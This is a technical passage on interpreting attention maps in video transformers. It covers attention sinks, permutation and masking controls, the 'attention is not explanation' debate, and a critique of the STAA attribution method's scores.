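Diagonals and bands are too common to be strong evidence about any particular action. Ha and colleagues repeatedly trained a video generator on 16-frame clips and saved the frame-to-frame matrices of its temporal heads during training. In one head, each frame gave 0.062 of its attention to itself early in training, almost exactly the uniform value of 1/16, and 0.764 by the end. Of 34 heads whose attention had become strongly concentrated in two training runs, 20 ended with a diagonal, 13 with a band and one with diffuse attention.

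The direction of a band was also partly arbitrary. The head at the same position in the network attended mainly to the next frame in one run and mainly to the previous frame in another that differed only in its random seed. Yang and colleagues found that in V-JEPA, patterns that are the same for every clip can partly replace such local heads.

Stripes can come from the way the tokens are arranged. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers*, found parallel stripes in the full token matrices of several video generators. These stripes connect each patch with the same area in other frames and fade as the frames get further apart. In ViViT they would be 196 tokens apart, the number of tokens in a slice. Adding up the weights by slice would turn them into an ordinary band, so only stripes that remain in the resulting 16 × 16 matrix are regular in time.

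Even attention at regular time intervals may not come from the video's content. Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* describes heads with geometric patterns in the first layer of an image transformer, including a corner head, an edges head and a "modulus" head. The patches enter that network as one long list, so it must have learned the geometry during training. A video transformer could learn regular intervals in time in the same way.

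Near-uniform rows are the easiest to overinterpret because attention to every frame can look like a summary of the whole action. An untrained head also has diffuse attention, and so does an average over heads with different preferences. *Head Forcing* (2026) calls heads with diffuse attention over all earlier frames "memory heads", alongside "local heads" with a diagonal and "anchor heads" with a bright stripe at the first frame. The name "memory heads" may be reasonable in a generator that has to stay consistent with its earlier frames.

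### A Minecraft agent with attention between frames

In most video transformers, a frame-to-frame pattern is a sum over many patches. The pattern is easier to read in VPT (Video PreTraining), an agent that plays Minecraft, because a convolutional network first processes each screen image and a transformer then attends from the current frame directly to earlier ones. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined all 64 of VPT's attention heads, 16 in each of four layers.

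VPT's memory holds 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. A successful attempt at its task, making a diamond pickaxe, takes 3 to 10 minutes, so Jucys and colleagues wondered how the agent keeps track of the stage it has reached. They plotted the highest attention weight across all heads for each frame in memory. The last three to four frames always received attention, as did a few older key frames, some of which stayed prominent as play continued. In a frame-to-frame matrix, the recent frames would appear as a band and the key frames as bright columns.

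Some key frames showed the moments after the agent had destroyed a block of dirt or cobblestone, or a message that it had made a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suggest that such frames mark the stage of the task, but call this speculative. Their caution is justified because a maximum over 64 heads also picks up accidental peaks, and these frames are only examples.

Jucys and colleagues' controls are more informative than the plot. One head attended mostly to every fourth frame. An obvious possible cause was the agent's arm animation, which repeats every four frames when the agent hits something. The researchers then fed the agent the first frame of an episode 1,000 times in a row. The stripes remained although nothing on the screen moved, so the head can produce them without a moving arm.

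Another head responded strongly to content. When Jucys and colleagues replaced the 50th frame with a picture of the open inventory, this head gave that frame full attention for most of the time it stayed in memory. The inventory may have mattered to the agent, or the frame may have stood out from its neighbours. Inserting a single blank frame at the same point would help distinguish between these explanations.

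They also set individual attention outputs to zero, one at a time. With 128 outputs in each of 64 heads, this took 8,192 runs for every frame of a 300-frame recording. Removing a single output meaningfully changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was uncertain, and had no effect when that probability was close to 0 or 100%. The result was almost identical on a logarithmic scale, so it wasn't just because probabilities have little room to move near their limits.

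Without any memory, the agent barely reached a tree, chopped a single log with difficulty and never crafted anything. Memory is clearly important, but this test removed the recent frames and the key frames together. Testing the guess about stages would require removing only the key frames and checking whether the agent loses track of which stage it is in.

### Attention sinks and registers

A bright column may also be an attention sink, a token that receives far more attention than its content seems to justify. Because each query's weights must add up to 1, trained networks often send surplus attention to a few tokens. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), these tokens tend to be the first token or a delimiter in language models and background patches in vision transformers.

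One such token can dominate a frame-to-frame matrix. Suppose a patch of wall in the first slice receives 30% of every query's attention and the other 70% spreads evenly over the clip. The first column then contains 0.344 in every row, and the other columns contain 0.044. The first slice looks about eight times as important as any other because of one patch out of 3,136.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced bright specks in the attention maps of image transformers to tokens with vectors about ten times as long as normal. In a large version of DINOv2, these made up 2.4% of all tokens. They appeared mostly in uniform background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

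These tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch. A linear probe identified the position of 22.8% of them, against 41.7% of ordinary tokens. But a classifier given just one of these tokens recognised types of aircraft with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% when given an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image. So if a heat map of a bowling clip is bright on an empty stretch of lane, the token there may contain information about the bowler or the pins.

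They fixed this by training the network with registers, a few extra learned tokens that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. The oversized vectors disappeared from the patches and the attention maps became smoother. One register was enough to remove the visible specks. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds registers to existing checkpoints without retraining them.

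ViViT-B has no registers, and its modest size doesn't rule out the problem. Among DINOv2 models, Darcet and colleagues found the long vectors only in the larger ones, but they also found them in a network of ViViT-B's size trained on labelled images.

Registers make patch maps cleaner but don't necessarily remove sinks. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes idle sinks, whose short value vectors add almost nothing, from sinks that broadcast shared information to the other tokens. Both kinds also occur among registers, so dropping the registers' columns from a map may discard attention that the model uses.

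*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that sinks obscured routine plots of a robot's attention over its three cameras. After the team added registers, further spare tokens and artificial sinks, the attention in the paper's example followed a bag of popcorn that the robot was reaching for. This is a single example, and it doesn't separate the effects of the three additions.

#### Sinks in video models

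Some video models have sinks too. Wen and colleagues found them consistently in the generator Mochi, occasionally in HunyuanVideo, and not at all in Wan or CogVideoX. In Mochi they occurred only in the last four layers, and more than 80% of the heads in the final two layers had them. The sink tokens were mostly in the first frame of the compressed video that the model works on, but their position within that frame varied.

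These sinks seem to contribute little to the output. Their value vectors were unusually short, and skipping every head with a sink, about 4% of all heads, did not reduce video quality, while skipping the same number of other heads did.

By contrast, *RainFusion2.0* (2025) reports that video quality drops noticeably when a generator leaves out attention to the first frame. The findings are compatible because Wen and colleagues removed only heads in which one position dominated, while leaving out the whole first frame also removes any useful attention to it. A bright first column can therefore include both attention to a single dominant position and useful attention to the first frame.

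In models that answer questions about video, the pattern extends to the most recent frame. In *Linear Scaling Video VLMs for Long Video Understanding*, Eyzaguirre, Wu and Niebles (2026) measured attention to earlier frames in three sizes of InternVL3, using 16 long videos with 128 frames each. They found that 256 earlier tokens, about as many as one frame contains, received 69 to 72% of this attention. The most recent frame received only 10 to 12%. In many heads, the first and last available frames together received most of the attention to earlier frames.

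Those models can attend only backwards, so the first frame is the only one that every later frame can attend to. ViViT attends in both directions, so its first slice has no such advantage. A bright first column in ViViT would need another explanation, such as its position embeddings. *Tango* (2026) found a similar cause in the image encoder of a video language model. The encoder's sink tokens sat near the corners of the frame, usually on background, and their unusually long vectors first appeared when the model added the position embeddings.

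*Tango* also masks sinks that stay in the same place across videos. Comparing videos can help check a bright column too. If the column is just as bright in clips of cooking and swimming, it doesn't mark the release of a bowling ball. Splitting the column into its 196 patches also helps, because a sink usually occupies a few background patches, while a key moment should draw attention to the bowler or the ball. Value-weighted attention then shows whether the tokens in the column contribute anything.

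None of this proves that a sink is useless. According to *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), suppressing the sinks in two image generators didn't reduce how well the pictures matched their descriptions. But it changed the pictures' appearance about six times as much as masking the same number of random tokens did.

### Permuting the slices

The most useful control for a temporal pattern is to rearrange the slices and recompute the attention matrix. This control can reuse the clips shuffled in whole tubelets for the shuffle test, but it measures changes in the attention rather than in the label.

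Suppose that position p of the new clip contains slice π(p) of the original. If a head follows content, its new matrix F′ is the old one with rows and columns rearranged in the same way as the slices:

F′(a, b) = F(π(a), π(b)).

If it follows position, the matrix stays as it was:

F′(a, b) = F(a, b).

The table applies this to a clip with four slices, using made-up weights. The permuted clip runs release, impact, run-up, roll.

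| Clip and type of head | Query | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | impact, position 4 | run-up 0.1 | release 0.6 | roll 0.1 | impact 0.2 |
| Permuted, follows content | impact, position 2 | release 0.6 | impact 0.2 | run-up 0.1 | roll 0.1 |
| Permuted, follows position | roll, position 4 | release 0.1 | impact 0.6 | run-up 0.1 | roll 0.2 |

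In the original clip, both heads appear to link the impact to the release. After the permutation, only one still does, while the other gives an attention weight of 0.6 to whatever is in position 2.

A strong diagonal matches both the content and position predictions, because a slice that attends to itself still does so after it has moved. Analysts should therefore exclude the diagonal when they compare F′ with the two predictions, for instance by correlation. A near-uniform matrix also matches both, because rearranging nearly equal values barely changes it.

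Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, formalized this for language models. They proved that a head can follow both position and content on the same input only if its attention to the earlier tokens is uniform. They also turned the permutation into two scores by swapping two blocks of the input at a time. The positional score uses cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) to compare the attention to the two places before and after the swap. The symbolic score, which measures how well attention follows content, makes the same comparison after exchanging the two original attention values.

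Suppose two slices receive attention of 0.30 and 0.05 before the swap, and the same two places receive 0.07 and 0.28 after it. Comparing (0.07, 0.28) with (0.30, 0.05) gives a positional score of 0.40. Comparing it with (0.05, 0.30) gives a symbolic score of 0.997, so this head almost entirely follows content. If the two slices had received 0.06 and 0.07 both before and after, both scores would be close to 1, and the swap would not show whether the head follows position or content.

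Urrutia and colleagues found that attention heads in Gemma 2, a language model, tended to follow position in early layers and content in late layers. Testing is needed to determine whether ViViT shows the same pattern. Its later layers will also rarely match either prediction exactly, because a permutation changes the information each token has received from other slices.

A head can follow a sequence only if its attention depends on both content and position. A perfect match with the content prediction wouldn't show that a head does this, because a head that links the impact to the release wherever they occur would make the same link in a clip where the pins fall first. Urrutia and colleagues proved a related result for simple one-layer models, where neither a purely positional nor a purely symbolic head can find the last occurrence of a symbol. The interesting heads are therefore those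 whose attention moves with the slices but changes in strength with their order.

### Reversed, frozen and edited clips

Reversing the clip permutes the frames while keeping neighbouring frames together and motion smooth. It is particularly useful for interpreting a band beside the diagonal. If the head attends to the previous position, the band stays on the same side when the clip is reversed, but if the head attends to whatever happened earlier in the original action, the band moves to the other side because those frames now come next.

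Repeating a single frame, as Jucys and colleagues did, removes all differences in content between the slices, so any pattern that remains must come from position. In ViViT, this also provides a positional baseline for each head on an ordinary-looking picture.

| Change to the clip | Follows position | Follows content in any order | Depends on content and order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permute the slices | matrix stays | matrix moves with the slices | links move, but their strength depends on the new order |
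| Reverse the clip | matrix stays | matrix turns by 180 degrees | links between phases weaken or change |
| Repeat one frame | pattern stays | rows become even | only a positional pattern can remain |
| Replace the release with more run-up | attention to that position stays | extra attention to the release disappears | extra attention to the release disappears |

The last row needs clips that are nearly identical except for one phase. Two separately filmed throws, such as the strike and the gutter ball that Chereddy compared, may also differ in their timing or camera angle. An edited copy is easier to control. For instance, the analyst can overwrite the release with copies of the last slice of the run-up. This adds an unnatural pause, so a second copy with an equally long pause in another phase is useful for comparison.

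Trained heads can also be compared with untrained ones, but this is a weak test because almost any trained head will look structured by comparison. Ha and colleagues measured a concentration of at most 0.013 in the first temporal layer at the start of training, compared with 0.424 after 1,000 steps. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, likewise found that untrained heads score high for both position and content, because their attention is nearly uniform.

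For ViViT, a stricter comparison is the network at the start of video training, with its image-trained weights and identical position embeddings in every slice. If that network produces the same diagonal or the same link between release and impact, the pattern comes from similarities between the pictures and doesn't require video training.

### A test for a coherent action sequence

The claim that "the model attends to a coherent action sequence" is too vague to test, because almost any attention matrix contains a bright cell that fits some part of the action. The analyst has to decide before looking at the matrix which cells count and how bright they must be.

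*CircuitProbe* (2025) calls a head in a video language model "temporal" only if the head consistently gives a sufficient share of its attention to the video, draws on several frames and spans a wide range of time. Fixed criteria like these keep researchers from picking heads by eye. However, a head that attends evenly to the whole video would seem to meet all three, so they can't show that a head responds to the phases of an action.

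In a stricter test, two annotators who haven't seen any attention maps mark where each phase (run-up, release, roll and impact) begins and ends in each clip. The analyst leaves out slices on which they disagree, then computes, for every phase after the first, the average attention its slices give to the preceding phase.

#### Choosing the baseline

A uniform baseline is too lenient because the preceding phase is also the nearest one in the past, so a head that always attends a few slices back will often beat this baseline without responding to the action. A fairer baseline predicts how much attention the preceding phase would receive from position alone, using the head's average attention at each distance, measured on unrelated clips.

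The following numbers are invented. In a 16-slice clip, the run-up covers slices 0 to 4, the release 5 and 6, the roll 7 to 12 and the impact 13 to 15. On unrelated clips, the head gives 0.30 of its attention to its own slice and 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 to the slices one, two and three back. The remaining 0.20 is spread evenly over the other 12 slices.

| Attention from one phase to the preceding one | Measured | Uniform baseline | Distance baseline | Excess over distance |
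|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to run-up | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Roll to release | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Impact to roll | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The uniform baseline is the number of slices in the preceding phase divided by 16. For the distance baseline, the analyst adds up the expected weights on those slices. Slice 7, the first of the roll, would give 0.25 to slice 6 and 0.15 to slice 5, for a total of 0.40 to the release. Slice 10 is farther from the release and would give it only 0.03. Averaged over the six slices of the roll, the expected share is 0.14.

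The distance between frames explains nearly all of the apparent strength of the link from release to run-up, which is 0.44 compared with 0.31 under even attention. Distance explains much less of the link from roll to release, and the average excess across the three transitions is 0.07.

#### Many clips and many heads

One clip can't show that this excess is more than chance. Suppose the analyst repeats the measurement on 60 new clips from different videos, and the mean excess is again 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The standard error is 0.12/√60, or about 0.015, so the mean is about 4.5 standard errors above zero. A one-sided test gives a p-value well below 0.0001.

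The analyst also has to allow for the number of heads tested. If none of ViViT's 144 heads responded to the phases, about seven would still pass a test at the 5% level, since 144 × 0.05 is 7.2. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144, or 0.00035. The head in the example passes this stricter threshold. A head with a mean excess of 0.03 and the same spread would have a p-value of about 0.03, which is significant on its own but not after correction.

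With enough data, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so the test also needs a minimum effect size. Ha and colleagues applied both criteria when they searched for heads that had become more concentrated during training. In their four main runs, between 226 and 496 heads were significant after correction for multiple tests. Only 16 to 75 also showed an increase in concentration of at least 0.1.

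They wrote the rule after seeing the results for one size of model, so they treated those results as part of developing the rule, then applied it unchanged to new runs with a larger model. A bowling study would do the same by settling the phases, the baseline and the minimum effect on one set of clips and reporting the results on another.

#### Adding the order of events

A head that passes responds to the phases themselves, not just to their distance in time, but it may do so regardless of their order. The reversed clips test whether order matters. When the example clip runs backwards, the release comes after the roll, and the distance baseline for attention from roll to release falls from 0.14 to 0.03.

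Ratios are safer to compare than differences here because the contributions of position and content are added in the scores before the softmax, so their effects on the attention weights roughly multiply. In the original clip, the release received 1.8 times as much attention from the roll as distance predicted. If the ratio stays at about 1.8 in reversed clips, which corresponds to a weight of 0.06, the head connects a rolling ball with its release whichever comes first. If the ratio falls to about 1, the head makes the connection only when the release comes before the roll, as a claim about a learned sequence requires.

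## Whether attention weights explain the prediction: the dispute and the masking tests

An attention head can link the phases of a throw in the right order and still have no effect on the label, because later layers may not use the information it collects. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drives a model's output, and plausible if it makes sense to people. An attention map that follows a bowling ball to the pins is plausible. Since 2019, when three papers on language models reached different conclusions, researchers have disagreed about whether attention maps are also faithful.

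### Three experiments on text

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. In most of these networks, a recurrent encoder reads the text in both directions and gives each word a vector, which can contain information from all the others. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and the rest of the network turns the average into an answer.

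Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with the gradient for each word using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts on hockey and baseball. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 for both.

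They also expected different weights to produce different answers. For one negative film review, randomly shuffling the weights among the words typically changed the output by only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that differed by nearly the maximum possible. An exception was the hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably determine the answer.

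In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the highest attention weight to zero, scaled up the others to sum to 1, and compared the result with removing a random item in the same way. In the main models, the items were the sentences of a text, usually ten or fewer. Across four datasets, neither removal changed the predicted label for 84 to 90% of the texts. For another 8 to 12%, removing the top item changed the label but removing the random item did not. High attention was therefore a sign of importance, but removing the top sentence alone rarely changed the label.

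They then removed items one after another until the label changed. For every model with an encoder, texts where a gradient ranking needed fewer removals than an attention ranking outnumbered texts where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, detached from the network that computes them. Finding some alternative is easy when a text has 179 words and the output is a single number. They proposed four tests:

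1. Replace the learned weights with uniform ones and retrain. On news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the attention weights had little to explain there. On diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
2. Train the same model with eight random seeds to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it varied a great deal, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable.
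3. Give the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, and check whether they help it.
4. Train a complete second model, an adversary, to imitate the first one's predictions with attention as different as possible.

The adversaries succeeded, though their attention weights were less extreme than those the text-by-text search had found. On film reviews, one adversary matched the original model's F1 score while its attention differed from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. But the simpler model mostly had poor F1 scores when guided by the adversaries' weights.

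| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

Another model can use the information in the original weights about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether "explanation" means a plausible account or a faithful one. They conceded that the adversaries should worry anyone looking for a single faithful account. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that a very different set of weights may also be a valid explanation. Researchers can't tell whether an adversary has found a second valid explanation or a meaningless one unless they know which explanations are plausible for the dataset.

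### What carries over to video transformers

The models in these experiments had one attention layer with one set of weights. The closest equivalent in ViViT is the classification token's attention in the last layer, just before the classifier. None of the experiments examined weights between input items, so they don't directly test a frame-to-frame matrix.

Jain and Wallace suspected, as did Serrano and Smith, that attention weights poorly reflected the importance of individual words because the encoder had already mixed information between the words. ViViT has the same problem, and it is probably worse there because tokens reaching the last layer have already exchanged information in 11 layers.

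In ViViT, too, different attention weights can produce the same output, and this can be proved without searching for them. Each head in the last layer takes a weighted average of 3,137 value vectors of 64 numbers each. By Carathéodory's theorem, exactly the same average can be produced from at most 65 of these vectors. An analyst could therefore move all of the classification token's attention in that head to about 2% of the tokens without changing the head's output. This is true of any network with these dimensions, trained or not, so it is not evidence that the learned weights are meaningless. But it rules out the claim that the model could have reached its label only by attending as the map shows.

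Serrano and Smith's removal tests are harder to apply to ViViT. If an analyst sets one attention weight to zero, the same information can still reach the classification token through other heads, other layers and tokens that picked it up earlier. A small effect is therefore weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than it was in their models. They listed multi-head attention and self-attention among the variants they had not tested.

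Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test has a direct equivalent in the version of ViViT's factorised encoder that averages the slices, which was only 3.0 points less accurate on Kinetics-400. An analyst can also easily adapt their third test by classifying each slice separately with an image model and averaging the scores twice, once with equal weights and once weighted by ViViT's attention to the slices. If the second average is more accurate, attention picks out informative moments, but that would not show that the model follows their order.

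### Where the debate stands

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review this literature and conclude that attention maps should be neither dismissed outright nor accepted uncritically. They consider the maps useful for forming hypotheses, which must then be tested by changing the network or its input. Most of the work they cover is on language. They also credit Serrano and Smith with a correlation of 0.28 between gradient scores and the effects of removing heads from BERT, but Serrano and Smith did not test BERT's heads. The number shouldn't be used until its real source is found.

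*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows that an attention map can reveal little about whether a model succeeds or fails. It examines a language model that is told not to use a particular word and sometimes uses it anyway. Attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it did not, and attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averaged over heads and layers, so a single head might still differ between the two outcomes.

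Kadem and Zheng give two criteria for faithfulness that an analyst can test on video. Removing what the explanation ranks as important should substantially reduce performance, and removing what it ranks as unimportant should not.

### The masking test

In the masking test, the analyst first ranks the clip's slices or patches, for example by the classification token's attention. The analyst then hides the highest-ranked part, runs the model again and records the score of the class the model first predicted. Repeating this, hiding more of the clip each time, gives a deletion curve. The ranking has to stay fixed throughout, because attention changes once parts of the clip are missing.

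The table shows made-up probabilities for a clip of two objects moving closer together, with three orders of removal.

| Slices hidden | Highest-ranked first | Random order | Lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Area under the curve | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The area under the curve is its average height, with the points joined by straight lines. A good ranking gives a small area when its top slices are removed first and a large area when they are removed last. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) uses the difference between these two areas as its faithfulness score, which here would be 0.33. The opposite procedure, insertion, starts with an empty input and adds the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger area is better (*Sparks of Explainability*, 2025).

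The test needs the random order because hiding half of a clip usually lowers the score whichever half it is, so the ranking can't be judged from a falling curve alone. With ten random orders and the two ranked ones, the test takes 12 × 16 = 192 runs per clip, which is practical for ViViT.

Random patches are a weak control within frames, however, because they are scattered and the object stays visible between them. Attention maps usually form clusters, which can cover the whole object. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, therefore also compare their maps with one that favours the centre of the picture, where the action often is. The attention map of an unrelated clip is another good control. It has similar clusters and positional biases, so only a ranking that reflects the clip being tested should beat it.

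The masking test also requires a clip whose label depends on more than one frame. A bowling clip that keeps its label when one frame replaces all the others may also keep it with 15 of its 16 slices hidden. All the curves are then nearly flat, and no ranking of moments can score well. Clips that passed the shuffle test are a better choice, but even with these, the masking test shows only which slices are needed to keep the label, not whether the model uses them in order.

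#### What to put in place of a hidden frame

A transformer like ViViT needs pixels in every tubelet, so hiding a slice usually means replacing it with something else, and the choice of replacement changes what the test measures.

| Replacement | What it removes | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | everything in the slice | a sudden flash |
| Average of the clip's frames | the positions of moving objects | blurred ghosts on an intact background |
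| Copy of the neighbouring slice | the change during that slice | a short pause, with all objects still visible |
| No token at all | the slice's tokens in every layer | fewer tokens than in training |

Setting the prepared pixels to 0 turns them light grey with ViViT's default processing, which produces values from −3 to 1, so 0 corresponds to a brightness of about 191 out of 255. A uniform slice of any colour in the middle of a throw is unlike anything in the training videos, so the model's score may fall because of the disturbance and not because the hidden slice contained evidence. Kadem and Zheng describe the same problem with removing attention heads, which can put the network in states that never occur in normal use. Hiding the same amount in random places is a useful comparison because it causes a similar disturbance.

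Transformers accept a variable number of tokens, so the analyst can leave out the hidden tokens instead of replacing them, as Englebert (2023) does in *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling*. In ViViT's joint-attention design, the analyst has to remove them after the model adds the position embeddings, so that the remaining tokens keep their places in time. An attention mask that stops all tokens from attending to the hidden ones gives the same label scores. In both cases, the softmax redistributes the missing attention among the remaining tokens. If the hidden tokens received 30% of a query's attention, each remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43, at least in the first layer.

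The choice of replacement can change which explanation method ranks first. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared methods on breast MRI scans using several replacements. Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal activations with gradients, and a gradient-weighted version of rollout were consistently the best two at deletion, but their order depended on the replacement. The paper chose attention masking as the most principled way to remove part of the input.

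Comparing two masking methods is more informative than using one when testing a claim about an action. Suppose dropping the release slices lowers the score by 0.40, but replacing them with copies of the last run-up slice lowers it by only 0.03. The prediction then depends on something in those moments that the neighbouring frames also show, such as the bowler or the lane, and hardly at all on the release itself.

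#### Neighbouring frames with the same information

With ViViT's usual sampling, each slice covers 0.16 seconds, so neighbouring slices often look almost the same. Hiding one may leave the prediction unchanged even if the moment it shows is decisive. Serrano and Smith suggested a similar reason why labels stayed the same in their tests: any one of several sentences may be enough to identify a text about sport.

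Suppose two slices show the release, and either one is enough for the model to add 0.40 to the score. Hiding one slice has no effect, but hiding both lowers the score by 0.40. Testing slices one at a time would therefore wrongly rate the release as unimportant. Hiding whole phases avoids this, as does measuring the importance of slices with Shapley values.

The Shapley value of a slice is the average change in the score when that slice is added, taken over all the orders in which the slices could be added. In the example, the first release slice added raises the score by 0.40 and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.20. In *Play Fair*, Price (2020) calculated these values for video frames by leaving frames out, and combined separate models for different clip lengths to avoid filling the gaps. The exact calculation for 16 slices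 requires 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations per clip, so analysts usually estimate the values from a sample.

Moving objects cause a related problem in space, because a mask that stays in one place hides the ball for only a moment. *Visually Explaining 3D CNN Predictions for Video Classification* (Uchiyama, 2023) uses a mask that follows the movement. The method was built for convolutional networks, but the same idea works with ViViT if the analyst marks the ball's patches in each slice and hides them together.

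### STAA: attention scores for frames and patches

In *STAA*, Wang and Liu (2024) ran the largest test of attention maps on video described here. Their method, spatio-temporal attention attribution, takes the attention weights from TimeSformer's last layer and averages them over all heads. It then either averages over the patches to get one score per frame or keeps the patches separate to get a map for each frame. A normal run of the model already produces the weights, so the method needs no gradients or additional runs.

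The raw maps flickered from frame to frame and spread over the whole picture. Wang and Liu therefore added a threshold for each frame,

θ_t = μ_t + λσ_t,

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the frame's attention values, and λ was 1 in the experiments. Values below the threshold become 0. If the values followed a normal distribution, about 16% of them would remain, or 31 of 196 patches. For display, each frame's map is then stretched to the full range from 0 to 1, so the overlays can't show which frames received more attention.

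It is unclear which weights Wang and Liu's method uses. Their printed formulas describe joint attention and average the weights over the patches as queries. In the last layer of a joint-attention model that reads its label from the classification token, those weights can't affect the label. But the 78.0% accuracy they quote for their model is the figure for divided attention. In the last layer of a divided-attention model, attention across time can still affect the label through the spatial step that follows, but attention from patch to patch within a frame can't.

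Wang and Liu compared STAA with two established methods, SHAP and LIME, on 12,000 Kinetics-400 videos, 30 from each class. SHAP estimated Shapley values for eight segments of each video. LIME hid random regions of each frame 1,000 times and fitted a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.

| Method | "Faithfulness" | "Monotonicity" | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.769 | −0.535 | 5.59 |
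| LIME | 0.525 | −0.411 | 46.83 |
| STAA, raw attention | 0.190 | 0.496 | 0.16 |
| STAA, with threshold | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.16 |

Wang and Liu conclude that STAA with the threshold significantly outperforms SHAP and LIME. STAA is clearly faster, at about 35 times the speed of SHAP and almost 300 times the speed of LIME, but the quality scores need closer examination.

#### Checking the faithfulness score

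The published formula is

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |f(x_i) − f(x_i without s_i)|,

where N is the number of clips, f is the model's prediction after rescaling, and s_i is the part of clip i that the explanation ranks as important. The experiments masked 70% of the regions ranked highest. Wang and Liu interpret a score near 1 as a sign that masking these regions changes the prediction significantly. But the formula subtracts the change from 1, so the score is high when masking changes little.

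| Method | Score | Average change according to the formula | Average change according to the interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.769 | 0.231 | 0.769 |
| LIME | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| STAA, raw attention | 0.190 | 0.810 | 0.190 |
| STAA, with threshold | 0.844 | 0.156 | 0.844 |

If the formula is right, raw attention found the decisive regions best of the four methods and thresholded attention found them worst. If the interpretation is right, the order is reversed. Anyone citing these scores should first check the published code to see which calculation produced them.

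The size of the improvement is puzzling under either reading. Within a frame, a threshold doesn't change the order of the patches that survive it, so the most important patches remain the same. All the other patches now tie at 0. If only 16% of patches survive, a mask over the top 70% has to include many of these tied patches, chosen arbitrarily. If the mask instead covers 70% of the surviving patches, it hides only about 11% of the picture, compared with 70% for raw attention. The prediction would then change less simply because more of the video is visible, and the printed formula would give a higher score.

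The comparison with LIME is also flawed because LIME's maps reflect what mattered to a different network. Wang and Liu ran LIME on an image transformer that classifies single frames, but used STAA and SHAP to explain TimeSformer.

#### Checking the monotonicity score

The monotonicity score is Kendall's τ between the fraction of the video masked and the fall in the class probability. It is 1 if the fall grows with every step. In the earlier deletion-curve example, all three orders have a τ of 1, including the random one and the one that hides the least important slices first, so the score mainly shows that the class probability falls further as more of the video is hidden.

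Nine masking steps give 36 pairs to compare, so a τ of 0.850 means that about three pairs are out of order. Wang and Liu report no score for a random ranking, so readers can't tell whether 0.850 is good. The negative scores for SHAP and LIME mean that the prediction tended to recover as more of the video was masked, which suggests a problem with the masks or the calculation and not just a poor ranking.

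A useful version of this experiment would hide the same number of patches for every method and report how far TimeSformer's score falls for each. It would add tests that hide random patches or the lowest-ranked ones. It would also use Something-Something v2, because shuffling the frames doesn't change TimeSformer's accuracy on Kinetics.

### Attention compared with gradients and other methods

Recent tests on still images are better controlled and mostly unfavourable to plain rollout. *What Helps—and What Hurts* removed each picture's 196 patches one by one by setting them to 0, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Each score below is the area under the curve when the lowest-ranked patches are removed first, minus the area when the highest-ranked are removed first, so higher is better. LRP distributes the class score backwards through the network, and AGCAM and BiCAM produce maps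 for a particular class.

| Images | Rollout | LRP | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| VOC, two classes | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.181 | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

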